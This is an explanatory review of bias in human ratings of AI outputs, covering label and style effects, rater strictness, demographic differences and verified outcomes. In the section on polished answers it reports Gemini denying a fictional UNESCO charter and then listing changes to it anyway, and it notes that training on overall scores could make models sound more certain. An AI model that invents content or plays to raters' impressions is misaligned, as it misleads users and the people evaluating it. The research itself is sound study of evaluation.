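# Can verifiable outcomes reduce bias in human ratings of AI outputs?

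## What counts as bias in a rating, and what counts as a verified outcome

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what AI systems produce, such as answers, code, summaries and advice. Their judgments influence how developers train models, how public leaderboards rank them and which ones customers buy. Some of the raters' errors lean in one direction. For instance, raters may favour longer answers regardless of content. Such an error becomes visible if someone can establish the right answer another way, by running the code or waiting for the predicted event. Whether known answers make ratings less biased is an empirical question, but answering it first requires definitions, because people use "bias" for several different things and "verified" for checks of very different strength.

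### Who rates AI outputs, and in what form

Ratings enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) describes how annotators compare responses to the same request and developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer and then scores the model's responses during training. A bias in the annotators' choices, such as favouring long responses or whichever response came first, can therefore affect everyone who later uses the model.

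Leaderboards gather ratings from the public. On Arena, the best known, visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, and the company's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue. In *New Product*, published under its earlier name, LMArena, the company wrote that laboratories use the feedback to build models and developers use it to choose tools, so the same votes inform training, rankings and purchases. Safety reviewers also need ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting how often a deliberate attack makes a system produce a toxic response, which requires somebody to decide which responses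 are toxic.

Raters either score one output on a scale or choose between two. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that scoring outputs one at a time does little to reveal small differences between them. Choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The two formats can also give conflicting results for the same outputs. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored pairs of responses side by side, and the resulting order conflicted with the order from separately collected scores in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people attend to different qualities when they compare. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), expert judges of aesthetic quality agreed somewhat more on choices than on scores. The experts used the scale in widely different ways. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends of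 the scale ranged from 10% to 81%.

### A rating as quality, bias and noise

A simple model makes sense of such figures. Write the score that a rater gives an output as

rating = quality + systematic error + noise.

Rating bias is a systematic error in ratings that depends on something other than the quality being rated, such as the length of the answer, the name on it, or the rater's habits. Averaging many ratings cancels random noise from lapses of attention, mood or ambiguous phrases, but it does not remove bias.

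Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare bias to a bent gunsight, which sends every shot to the same wrong place, and noise to poor marksmen, who scatter their shots around the bullseye. The average of the squared errors equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, an equation that Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes from the same three authors' book *Noise*.

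In an invented example, a long answer deserves 6 out of 10 and a short one deserves 6.5. Every rater gives the long answer an extra point for its length, and every rater's scores scatter independently around their mean with a standard deviation of 2. With a single rater, the average squared error for the long answer is 5, of which 1 comes from the bias and 4 from the scatter. With the mean of 100 raters it falls to 1.04, and no panel, however large, gets it below 1. Adding raters also makes the ranking worse, because it removes the noise that sometimes offset the bias. If the scatter follows a normal curve, one rater puts the long, inferior answer first about 57% of the time, the mean of 25 raters about 81% of the time and the mean of 100 raters about 96% of the time. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) states the general rule that combining answers resolves random error but can amplify an error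 that the raters share.

Asking raters to pick the better of two answers removes the bias of a rater who scores everything a point low, because both answers lose the same point. It doesn't remove a rater's extra point for length, because only the longer answer gets it.

Individual differences in strictness can still distort results where raters give scores. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent, which a company's reviewers scored on nine families of faults. Two reviewers who worked on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. When the stricter one joined partway through, the raw scores went flat, even though the adjusted scores showed the agent improving by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. The stricter reviewer nevertheless flagged critical failures less often than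 his colleague did. This is a preliminary working paper about one company and essentially two people, so the size of the gap may not carry over elsewhere. Other companies should still expect the same kind of distortion, because any change of staff changes the mix of scoring habits that goes into an average.

When many raters differ in strictness, the differences mostly average out, but a habit they all share does not, and agreement among them cannot reveal it. Faithfulness ratings are a likely example. A summary is faithful to its source only if every sentence is, yet the human labels in *Averaging Bias* (2026) often tracked the faithfulness of the average sentence better than that of the worst one. Raters who all judge this way will agree with each other. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found something comparable among nine language models that rated social media comments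 for hatefulness. The models agreed well on the question about violence (0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), but the statistical analysis showed that the answer options did not work as an ordered scale at all.

Statistical methods for combining annotators' answers go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, and *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) describes how later versions also account for task difficulty and similarity between workers. These methods estimate each annotator's reliability largely from agreement among annotators, so without further assumptions or outside information, they will treat a mistake that every annotator makes as the correct answer.

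### Disagreement between groups, labels and authors

People often use the word "bias" for three different effects. An AI system's answer to a question about back pain can show how they differ.

Suppose women rate an answer 3.8 on average and men rate it 4.2. This is a rater-group difference, a gap between the average ratings that demographic groups give the same outputs, and it may or may not be bias. Whether either group approves more wrong answers has to be measured separately.

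A label effect is a change in a rating caused by what the rater is told about the source, with the content held fixed. A study can test for it by giving all raters the same text, telling half that a doctor wrote it and half that a chatbot did, and comparing the scores. A reaction to style is similar, but length, layout and tone are part of the output, so changing the label doesn't remove them. Experiments have found both effects.

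Finally, some raters might see the same text credited to a doctor with a woman's name, and others to a doctor with a man's name. If the name changes the ratings, that is author-group bias, the change in a rating caused by the gender, race or other group of the person credited with the work. A rater-group difference is a difference in ratings between groups of raters, and either can exist without the other. Men and women may score the back-pain answer differently even if the name doesn't affect either group's scores, or they may agree and both score it lower under a woman's name.

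The remedies differ as well. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, a study of large-scale exams, estimates graders' severity and relies on anonymisation to address bias over a writer's identity. Removing the writer's name does not correct for a grader's severity or for bias over style.

### When a difference is a bias

Zhang and Esposito measured the gap between their two reviewers with some precision, but they say they cannot tell which reviewer was right. Kahneman and colleagues explain why by comparing judgments to shots at a target. Someone who sees only the back of the target can tell how widely the shots scatter, but not how far they landed from the bullseye on the front. Ratings alone likewise show only how much raters disagree. We can't say that a rater or group is biased without knowing the correct rating.

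In test theory, according to *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures*, a measurement is free of bias when the probability of a response, given the true level of the thing measured, does not depend on the person's race, sex or social position. Testing for bias therefore means comparing groups at equal true levels, not their raw averages. In *Time to Renovate the Humor Styles Questionnaire?*, men scored at least slightly higher than women on all four of the questionnaire's scales, yet no item crossed the threshold for gender bias when the analysis compared men and women with the same estimated trait. Those estimates came from the questionnaire's own answers, however, so the analysis could not have detected a bias that affected every item equally. An outside standard can reveal such a bias, provided that the standard is itself sound.

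Some experiments show raters identical text but randomly vary the label or author's name attached to it. A gap in average ratings then shows that the label or name affected them, even if the experimenter doesn't know what rating the text deserves. Calling the gap a bias still requires assuming that the label carries no real information about quality. Experiments on an author's race or gender are usually designed around that assumption. It is less obvious for a label like "a doctor wrote this", because a rater who cannot check medical advice has some reason to trust a doctor's more.

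Questions of taste and values may have no true answer. Error presupposes a true value, so the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", as Hai-Jew quotes from *Noise*. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when an item has more than one correct rating, for example when the toxicity of a remark depends on the cultural setting. Forcing a yes-or-no rating hides this problem. They had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of comments in place of people, and the model that scored best on the usual measures of agreement performed 34% worse than the one they would have selected after allowing for several acceptable answers. If two groups of raters disagree about a crude joke or a political compromise, this shows a difference between the raters, but it is evidence of bias only relative to a fixed standard, such as a written policy on what counts as toxic.

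Many ratings mix the two kinds of question. The interview reviewers differed by 1.40 standard deviations on latency, where they had to decide how long a pause is too long, but they agreed on whether the video had frozen.

### A scale of verifiability

A verified outcome is a result established independently of the rater's opinion, such as a known correct answer, a program that runs, or an event that happened. The verifier is the procedure that establishes it: a test suite, an answer key, an expert audit or a later measurement. Many of the tasks that interest designers of rating studies fall between verifiable and non-verifiable, though AI researchers often sort tasks into just those two categories. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), for instance, classes maths and executable code as verifiable and aesthetics and creativity as non-verifiable.

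| Output | Verifier | When the outcome arrives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Recalculation or answer key | At once | Whether the explanation is clear |
| Code with tests | Test suite | Seconds to hours | Faults the tests miss, ease of maintenance |
| Factual claims | Records, sources, expert audit | Minutes to days | Emphasis, omissions, disputed sources |
| Forecasts | The event | On the date forecast | Whether a single probability was well judged |
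| Medical advice | Expert audit, the patient's later health | Days to years, sometimes never | What other advice would have done |
| Fiction | None for literary merit | Never | Nearly everything except spelling or a set form |

How easily a task can be checked depends partly on preparation. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese blog post by NOTA6 (2026), summarises his five conditions for easy checking: there is an objective right and wrong, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result tracks real quality closely, and the check can grade answers as well as pass or fail them. Contest maths meets most of these conditions once somebody has prepared the answers, and code does once somebody has written thorough tests.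 Factual prose is harder to check because verifying every fact in an article can take longer than writing it.

Even for highly verifiable tasks, a verifier checks something narrower than quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, rates the gap between check and goal as low for maths and low to medium for code, where weak tests let bad programs pass. In maths, the usual problem is that the checking software misreads a correct answer or receives one that has been cut short. The gap is wider for question answering by search, where the check measures overlap with a reference answer, so an imprecise passage can still earn credit.

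Forecasts and medical advice raise a different problem, because even a clear outcome may be weak evidence of the quality of the work. A forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance was not wrong because the day stayed dry. It takes many forecasts to show whether it rains on about 70% of the days she gives that chance. Similarly, a patient can get worse after sound advice or recover after bad advice. Verified outcomes can therefore introduce outcome bias, which is judging the quality of a decision or piece of work by how it turned out, beyond what the result shows about its quality. For example, a rater might mark down sound advice because one patient got worse after following it.

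### Four uses of a verified outcome

The most direct way to use a verified outcome is to replace the rating with it. In training, a program awards points by comparing the model's answer with the known one, so no human preference is involved. However, qualities the program doesn't check earn no reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models trained this way with models trained on a reward model, using AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers. Verifier-trained models scored 29.9 after training on maths questions and 35.1 after training on general web questions. Models trained on a reward model scored 34.3 and 47.8 with the same two kinds of question, and 61.2 with chat requests. Because a language model judges the answers in AlpacaEval 2, the result shows that verifier training leaves out qualities such judges favour, but not that those qualities make answers better.

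A study can instead tell raters the outcome before they score the code, for example that it failed two tests. Raters can still weigh clarity or tone, but their scores are at risk of outcome bias.

The third use is to measure the raters. The designer mixes in gold items, which are outputs whose correct rating is already known, and calculates two rates for each rater. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs the rater approves, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs the rater approves. Suppose that 60 of 100 programs work and 40 do not. One rater approves 54 working programs and 20 broken ones, for rates of 90% and 50%. Another approves 36 working programs and 2 broken ones, for rates of 60% and 5%. Both are right about 74 programs, but only the first would let half of the broken code into use. Both rates depend on the "known" ratings being correct. *A Framework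 for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) notes that such labels often come from human raters, and a panel's majority vote carries whatever bias the panel shares.

Lastly, verified outcomes can be used to correct the ratings of outputs that weren't checked. If an audit of 200 outputs out of 10,000 finds that raters score long answers one point too high, an analyst can subtract a point from the ratings of long answers among the remaining 9,800. The 200 must be a random sample, or the analyst must know how their selection differed from one. Otherwise the correction suffers from verification bias, the error in estimated accuracy that arises when the checked cases are not a random sample of all cases. For example, a company that audits only the outputs its raters approved will miss the good ones they rejected. Because every audited output was approved, the company would calculate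 true and false acceptance rates of 100%, regardless of how accurate its raters are.

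## How style, labels and expectations shift ratings

Readers may score a chatbot's stories above a novelist's because the stories are better. They may also be responding to smooth prose, the name on the page, or what they have heard about the chatbot. A study can separate these explanations by keeping the content the same, changing one cue, and randomly assigning raters to the versions. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave readers identical stories written by people and varied only what readers were told about the author. Readers were less absorbed in a story set in the present day if they believed an AI had written it, though the effect was smaller for science fiction.

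### Crossing the label with the true author

An experiment with a single text measures the label effect but cannot show whether AI or human writing is better. To learn both, researchers need texts of both kinds, each with a true label for some readers and a false one for others. In an invented example, readers like an AI's story half a point more than a novelist's, and they take half a point off anything they think an AI wrote:

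| Story | Readers think a person wrote it | Readers think an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| The novelist's | 6.5 | 6.0 |

When a study labels both stories truthfully, both score 6.5, because raters' preference for the AI's text and their penalty for its label happen to cancel out. Detecting either effect requires showing the stories with false labels too.

In a 2026 study, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with a label that was sometimes false. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories had an advantage of 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. Digital Trends reports that stories labelled as human nevertheless scored better than stories labelled as AI, whoever had written them.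 The label finding is more reliable because the label shifted ratings of the same texts. Three stories on each side are too few to rank ChatGPT against human writers in general, since three stronger human stories might have reversed the result.

Sears and Weisberg also gave 905 other people one story of each kind and asked which was which. According to Arab48's *القرّاء يفضّلون قصص "تشات جي بي تي" رغم تحيّزهم للكتّاب* (2026), about 40% answered correctly in one experiment and 52% in another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For stories like these, hiding the label should remove most of the penalty, because readers can't reliably tell which story to penalize.

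Other experiments have found the same penalty. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen of them, with 27,491 participants in total. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, which appears to cover the same research, adds that the penalty persisted even when the researchers tried to reduce it.

### How much would hiding the label change?

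*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested how people and AI models judge writing when authorship labels are true, swapped or absent. The comparison between true labels and none is the useful one for someone designing a study. The passages came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. The researchers paired thirty of his versions, in English translation, with versions GPT-4 wrote in the same styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models compared the paired passages and chose the one that better matched the style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

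| Labels on the two passages | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI judges that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin define the bias as the difference between the last two rows, which is the effect of moving the human label from one passage to the other. It is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for AI judges. Real evaluations rarely swap labels, so the first two rows matter more in practice. Correct labels lowered the preference for GPT-4's passages by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among AI judges. Among people, this turned a modest preference for GPT-4's passages into no clear preference.

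Some of the effect on human raters may come from Queneau's reputation, since the labels they saw were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Because Queneau invented the exercises, raters could also reasonably take his version as the standard for the style. The researchers repeated the test on AI judges only, first with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and then with a label that credited "an award-winning AI". They found a similar bias both times. Nobody knows how much of the 13.7 points would remain if people saw the plain labels. Sears and Weisberg found a penalty without naming a famous author, so reputation probably doesn't explain all of it.

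The AI judges' bias also appeared when models other than GPT-4 wrote the passages. In a second study, 14 models judged passages by all 14, and the gap between swapped and correct labels was 25.8 points. Developers who use language models to grade creative work can easily avoid this problem by deleting every mention of the source before the judge reads the text.

People can rate a work lower without using it less. In an experiment in *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 people were shown a short story by ChatGPT that was labelled as either human or AI writing. They judged its content and stated how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. According to Johnson (2025), people said they preferred human writing, but most invested the same time and money whichever label they saw. A company that wants to predict sales from ratings should therefore check whether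 a label changes purchases as well as ratings.

### When the cue is part of the answer

Style is harder to test than a label because it is difficult to change an answer's tone without changing what it claims. A model that writes cautiously may also make fewer factual statements, and so fewer mistakes. If raters find fewer errors in confident answers, the researcher needs a separate estimate of the true error rate to tell whether the confidence misled the raters or the answers were more accurate.

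*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how an answer's tone affects the errors people report. Language models were given hidden instructions to answer either assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Compared with answers given without special instructions, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

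That reversal is strong evidence that raters weren't merely noticing a real difference in accuracy. However, the researchers who proposed the hypothesis also made the reference ratings, which they acknowledge are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings".

In this study, tone swayed raters even when a separate question asked them about facts. As an attention check, the researchers also paired some answers with requests they did not belong to. Crowdworkers rated those answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence each specific judgment. Adding more questions to a rating form may therefore not produce independent judgments.

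A single overall score may also give factual errors little weight, even when raters notice them. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with error reports from a different group of raters. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect relationship. The correlation cannot show whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or quality makes them seem more assertive. Either way, training a model on overall scores could make it sound more certain.

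The models in that experiment date from 2023, and chatbots now write long, polished answers with references. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. They tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or did not support the answer. One evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief to be justified.

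The third round included questions about things that did not exist, such as what a new UNESCO charter on AI education had changed. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the problem, even though they knew the experiment's purpose.

This study is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment on assertive wording. It had only three evaluators, all from the research team, and they never saw the same answer with and without its references. They may have liked long answers for some other reason. The study still shows that trained people can miss errors even when they know they are looking for them. Oliveira and colleagues also cite 2025 experimental work by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer answers raised people's trust even when the answers were less accurate.

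To test how references affect ratings, a researcher could show the same answer to three groups of raters, one with no references, one with three relevant references, and one with three irrelevant ones. Relevant references can justify a higher rating because they let the reader check the claims. If irrelevant references raise ratings just as much, raters are rewarding the appearance of support.

### When raters guess the source

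Style can also cause a label effect in a study that shows no labels, because raters who think they recognise AI writing may penalise it as much as if it were labelled.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers at an American master's programme in public policy each read up to 100 real essays, half of them probably AI-written according to detection software. The officers rated each essay against a typical one and estimated how likely it was that AI had written it. Given a random pair of one AI essay and one human essay, they would rank the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, which is well above chance and better than the readers of short stories did.

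The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Each step up a six-step scale of suspicion was associated with a rating about 0.11 lower, after adjusting for essay quality and the applicant's background. Whether the software classed the essay as AI-written made no detectable difference once the analysis included suspicion and quality. An applicant who wrote every word herself could therefore receive a lower rating if her prose sounded like a chatbot's.

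Because the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, the relationship could run in the other direction. An officer might find an essay hollow and conclude that AI wrote it. The adjustment for quality only partly rules this out. It uses a language model's grades on seven qualities, weighted to predict the officers' own ratings. The resulting score correlates with those ratings at 0.70, so officers may still see faults that the model misses. Telling officers, at random, that software had or had not flagged an essay would settle the direction of causation.

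The programme also forbade applicants to use AI, so some officers may have been penalising applicants for breaking that rule. That could be a fair reason to reject an applicant, but the officers were asked how the essay compared with a typical one.

Actual admissions decisions were consistent with the officers' ratings. Among applicants with similar files and essays of similar quality, each AI-written essay was associated with a 2.6 percentage point lower chance of admission in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, or about 6 points for a typical applicant who used AI. The admissions office did not screen essays with detection software. Isley and colleagues also found that essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially in grammar, style and clarity, so on average applicants who used AI submitted stronger essays but were admitted less often than comparable applicants who did not use it.

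A study that hides source labels should therefore check whether raters can still identify the sources. The simplest way is to ask them to guess the source of each output after they finish scoring, since asking earlier could prompt them to think about the source while they score.

### What people expect before they start

Most people who rate a chatbot have already heard something about it, perhaps from an advertisement, a benchmark score or a colleague. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a description of a model beforehand still affects people's opinions after they have used it.

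They recruited 162 people in the United States and assigned each at random to one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Within each family, the models ranged from weak to strong. Before starting, each person read a page that named a model and gave its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they had been assigned, a third about a stronger one, and a third about a weaker one. Someone assigned GPT-3.5, for example, might read that she had GPT-5.

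Everyone then did three tasks with the model's help. The first had a fixed target, since participants had to produce an image as close as possible to one they had seen. In the second, they wrote a persuasive message for a sales job, following a written brief. In the third, they invented funny phrases from sets of letters, where quality was largely a matter of taste. Participants rated the model before and after the session, and after each task they said whether it had met their expectations.

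Before using the model, people who read an overstated description of it expected it to be more intelligent than people who read an understated one did (5.46 versus 4.79 on a seven-point scale). They also expected it to be more useful and easier to use (4.21 versus 3.96 out of 5). After using the model, people who had read an overstated description lowered their ratings and those who had read an understated one raised theirs, which narrowed both gaps but did not close them.

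The remaining gap is more impressive than it looks. A description cannot overstate the strongest model in a family or understate the weakest, so two thirds of the people given overstated descriptions were using the weakest models, while two thirds of those given understated descriptions were using the strongest. The people given overstated descriptions still left with the better opinion, even though they were generally using weaker models.

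Expectations also changed how people worked. On the letter task, people given overstated descriptions sent more but shorter messages, and their final answers stayed closer to the model's wording. Those given understated descriptions wrote longer messages and treated the exchange more as a collaboration. The descriptions had their largest effect on this task, possibly because it was the most subjective or because it always came last and the effect had built up over the session.

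Despite these differences, the description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work. Stronger models led to better work regardless of the description.

### Satisfaction and measured performance

Morabito and colleagues then asked what predicted the change in each person's opinion of the model. All the figures below are standardised, so a value of 0.50 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor went with a rise of half a standard deviation in the rating.

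| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither figure for quality differs reliably from zero, but the other four clearly do. This suggests that people's opinions were much more closely related to how the session felt than to the quality of what they produced.

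GPT-5 scored the finished work, but the procedure included no step for showing participants those scores, so they gave their final ratings with only their own sense of how well they had done. The study therefore shows how people rate a model when nobody tells them the outcome. It doesn't show that people ignore good results, because it didn't test how they would rate the model if they knew the outcome.

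GPT-5's quality scores were also noisy. They correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings of a sample of the work, and the human raters agreed with one another no better. For work done with GPT models, the correlation was 0.18, which could be due to chance. This noise weakens the measured correlation between quality and opinion, so the true correlation may be stronger than the table suggests. Even if the scores were accurate, a sample of 162 could not rule out a correlation of up to about 0.26 between quality and the change in rated intelligence.

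The strong result for expectations also has a weakness. Someone who says that a model exceeded her expectations is nearly saying that her opinion of it rose, so the two answers would agree whatever caused the change. The researchers reply that they asked the questions at different times and on different scales. That reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. The study's firmest evidence is the effect of the descriptions, because the researchers assigned those at random.

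Users' confidence in their own ability to do the task was a poor guide to measured benefit. People whose work scored higher gained slightly more confidence, but the correlation was only 0.21, so one explains about 4% of the variation in the other. A company can learn something about morale by asking its staff whether an AI tool has made them better at their jobs, but it has to measure their work to find out whether the work has improved.

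Morabito and colleagues argue that the votes behind public leaderboards measure voters' expectations at least as much as the models themselves, but their experiment doesn't establish that. Each participant rated one model and knew its supposed name, whereas voters on Arena compare two anonymous answers and can't apply a reputation unless they recognise a model by its style. The finding applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and to the rating buttons inside a product, where users know which model they have. Companies often can't hide the name there, but they can ask new users what they expect before their first session and compare ratings among users who had the same expectations.

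## Testing whether demographic groups of raters are biased or only differ

When a company asks people to compare its models, raters in their twenties may pick a different winner from raters in their sixties. If the ratings concern taste, this shows that the two groups want different things, but if they concern facts, the company needs an answer key to find out whether one group approves more mistakes than the other.

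### Rankings change with the raters

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies and therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie, first on four qualities and then overall.

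The researchers compared each model's rank within a group with its rank among all participants. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

Some of this movement must be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Shuffling the age labels among participants and recalculating the average shift would show how much movement chance alone produces. But noise should affect the politics and ethnicity figures at least as much as the age figure, since politics and ethnicity divide the same participants into more groups. The larger shift for age is therefore probably real.

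It is less clear that younger and older people want different things from a model, because they may have asked about different topics. In an earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 models available in late 2023. Older people asked about elections and travel more often than younger people. The topic also affected the rankings. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but poorly when people could ask about anything. A group can therefore rank a model highly because its members happen to ask questions that the model answers well.

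Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking the models using only participants who had each held the same number of free, value-related and controversial conversations. The rankings still differed by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings, so a shift of several places in a small regional group is weak evidence that people in that region have different preferences. HUMAINE has far more people per group, though it covers only two countries and doesn't balance topics.

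### Do groups agree more about performance than style?

We might expect groups to disagree about tone or trustworthiness but to agree about whether a model did what they asked. HUMAINE collected the ratings needed to test this, but the published results don't show how rankings shift by group for each quality. They do show ties by age. On communication style, all age groups declared ties in 17% to 20% of comparisons. On task performance, ties rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest.

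Tie rates measure how often people see a difference between models, so two groups could have identical tie rates and still prefer opposite models. The age gap in ties was larger for performance than for style, which is evidence against the idea that age matters only for style. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may find it harder to tell models apart on usefulness. If so, an answer key would show whether the younger participants were detecting real differences in accuracy or were just more willing to choose.

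Trust is even harder to interpret, because participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons. Most conversations, such as those about sport or cooking, probably gave people little reason to trust one model more than the other. Groups could appear to agree about safety only because nobody had tested the models on it.

### Giving every group the same outputs

Researchers can remove differences in topic by having everyone rate the same material. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) did this with 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups, and each person rated every conversation. They excluded 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

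The DICES paper describes the differences between raters as diversity and deliberately avoids calling them bias, because people with different experiences may reasonably disagree about what is safe. The argument for keeping such disagreement in the data concerns outputs that nobody can check. DICES also has a second set of labels from the company's own safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters, and these labels are more useful for measuring bias.

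The majority of raters disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes in applying a shared standard would be unlikely to lean so heavily in one direction. Measured against the company's policy, the crowd as a whole was lenient, and comparing demographic groups with each other would not have revealed this. The experts may be too strict, however. Their labels are evidence of what the policy requires, but they can't establish that the policy is right.

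*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) compared groups on several language tasks in a dataset called POPQUORN. In one task, 262 Americans rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were on a five-point scale. Men's and women's ratings did not differ detectably. Compared with Asian participants, Black participants rated the comments 0.18 points higher and Hispanic participants rated them 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25.

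These estimates are probably less certain than the reported statistics imply. The analysis accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not for differences in how strict individual raters were, and each rater rated 50 comments. If a small ethnic group includes a few unusually strict people, they contribute hundreds of ratings, and their strictness can look like a trait of the group.

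Even a well-measured gap between groups' ratings would not show which group was biased. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender raters tended to find comments attacking their own group more toxic than other raters did. The raters from the targeted group may be oversensitive, or they may recognise insults that others miss.

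### Differences within groups

We also can't predict much about a particular rater from their group's average. In the earlier example, women rated the answer about back pain 3.8 on average and men rated it 4.2. If scores within each sex followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a randomly chosen woman would still give a higher score than a randomly chosen man about 39% of the time. In a panel with equal numbers of men and women, sex would explain only about 4% of the variation in scores. Assuming that individuals behave like their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

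Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much group membership helps predict individual ratings. They used 111,780 ratings that 5,002 Americans gave to the toxicity of online comments. Their basic model used each person's earlier ratings to predict how they would rate new comments. A second version also used their age, sex, education or sexual orientation. A third used the same groups but shuffled people among them at random, so that any benefit from making the model larger would appear there too.

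Adding people's real groups to the model did not improve its predictions. For men, the basic model scored 68.0 out of 100 on a measure of predictive accuracy, the version with real groups by sex scored 67.7, and the version with shuffled groups scored 67.6. No difference between the versions was statistically significant for any group.

This result is compatible with real differences between group averages. A person's earlier ratings already show how strict they are, so including their age adds little to a model's predictions. A company with enough ratings from each person should therefore adjust for individual habits. A demographic average is a poor substitute, though it may be useful for a new rater.

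A smaller experiment shows how easily a study can miss a group difference. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) asked 57 employees of one multinational company to compare harmful AI responses with versions that another model had edited to remove the harm. The employees preferred the edited version 66.8% of the time, and location, first language and experience had no statistically significant effect on this overall preference. Yet the estimated differences were large. Speakers of South Asian languages, for example, were 50% less likely than native English speakers to choose the edited version. There were only nine such speakers, so the lack of significance does not show that the groups agreed.

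Language had a significant effect when participants judged fairness. Candello and colleagues report that people whose first language was not English were 85% less likely to choose the edited response. That figure must refer to odds, since participants overall chose it 88% of the time. The experiment did not test for differences by age, sex or race.

### Separating leniency from skill

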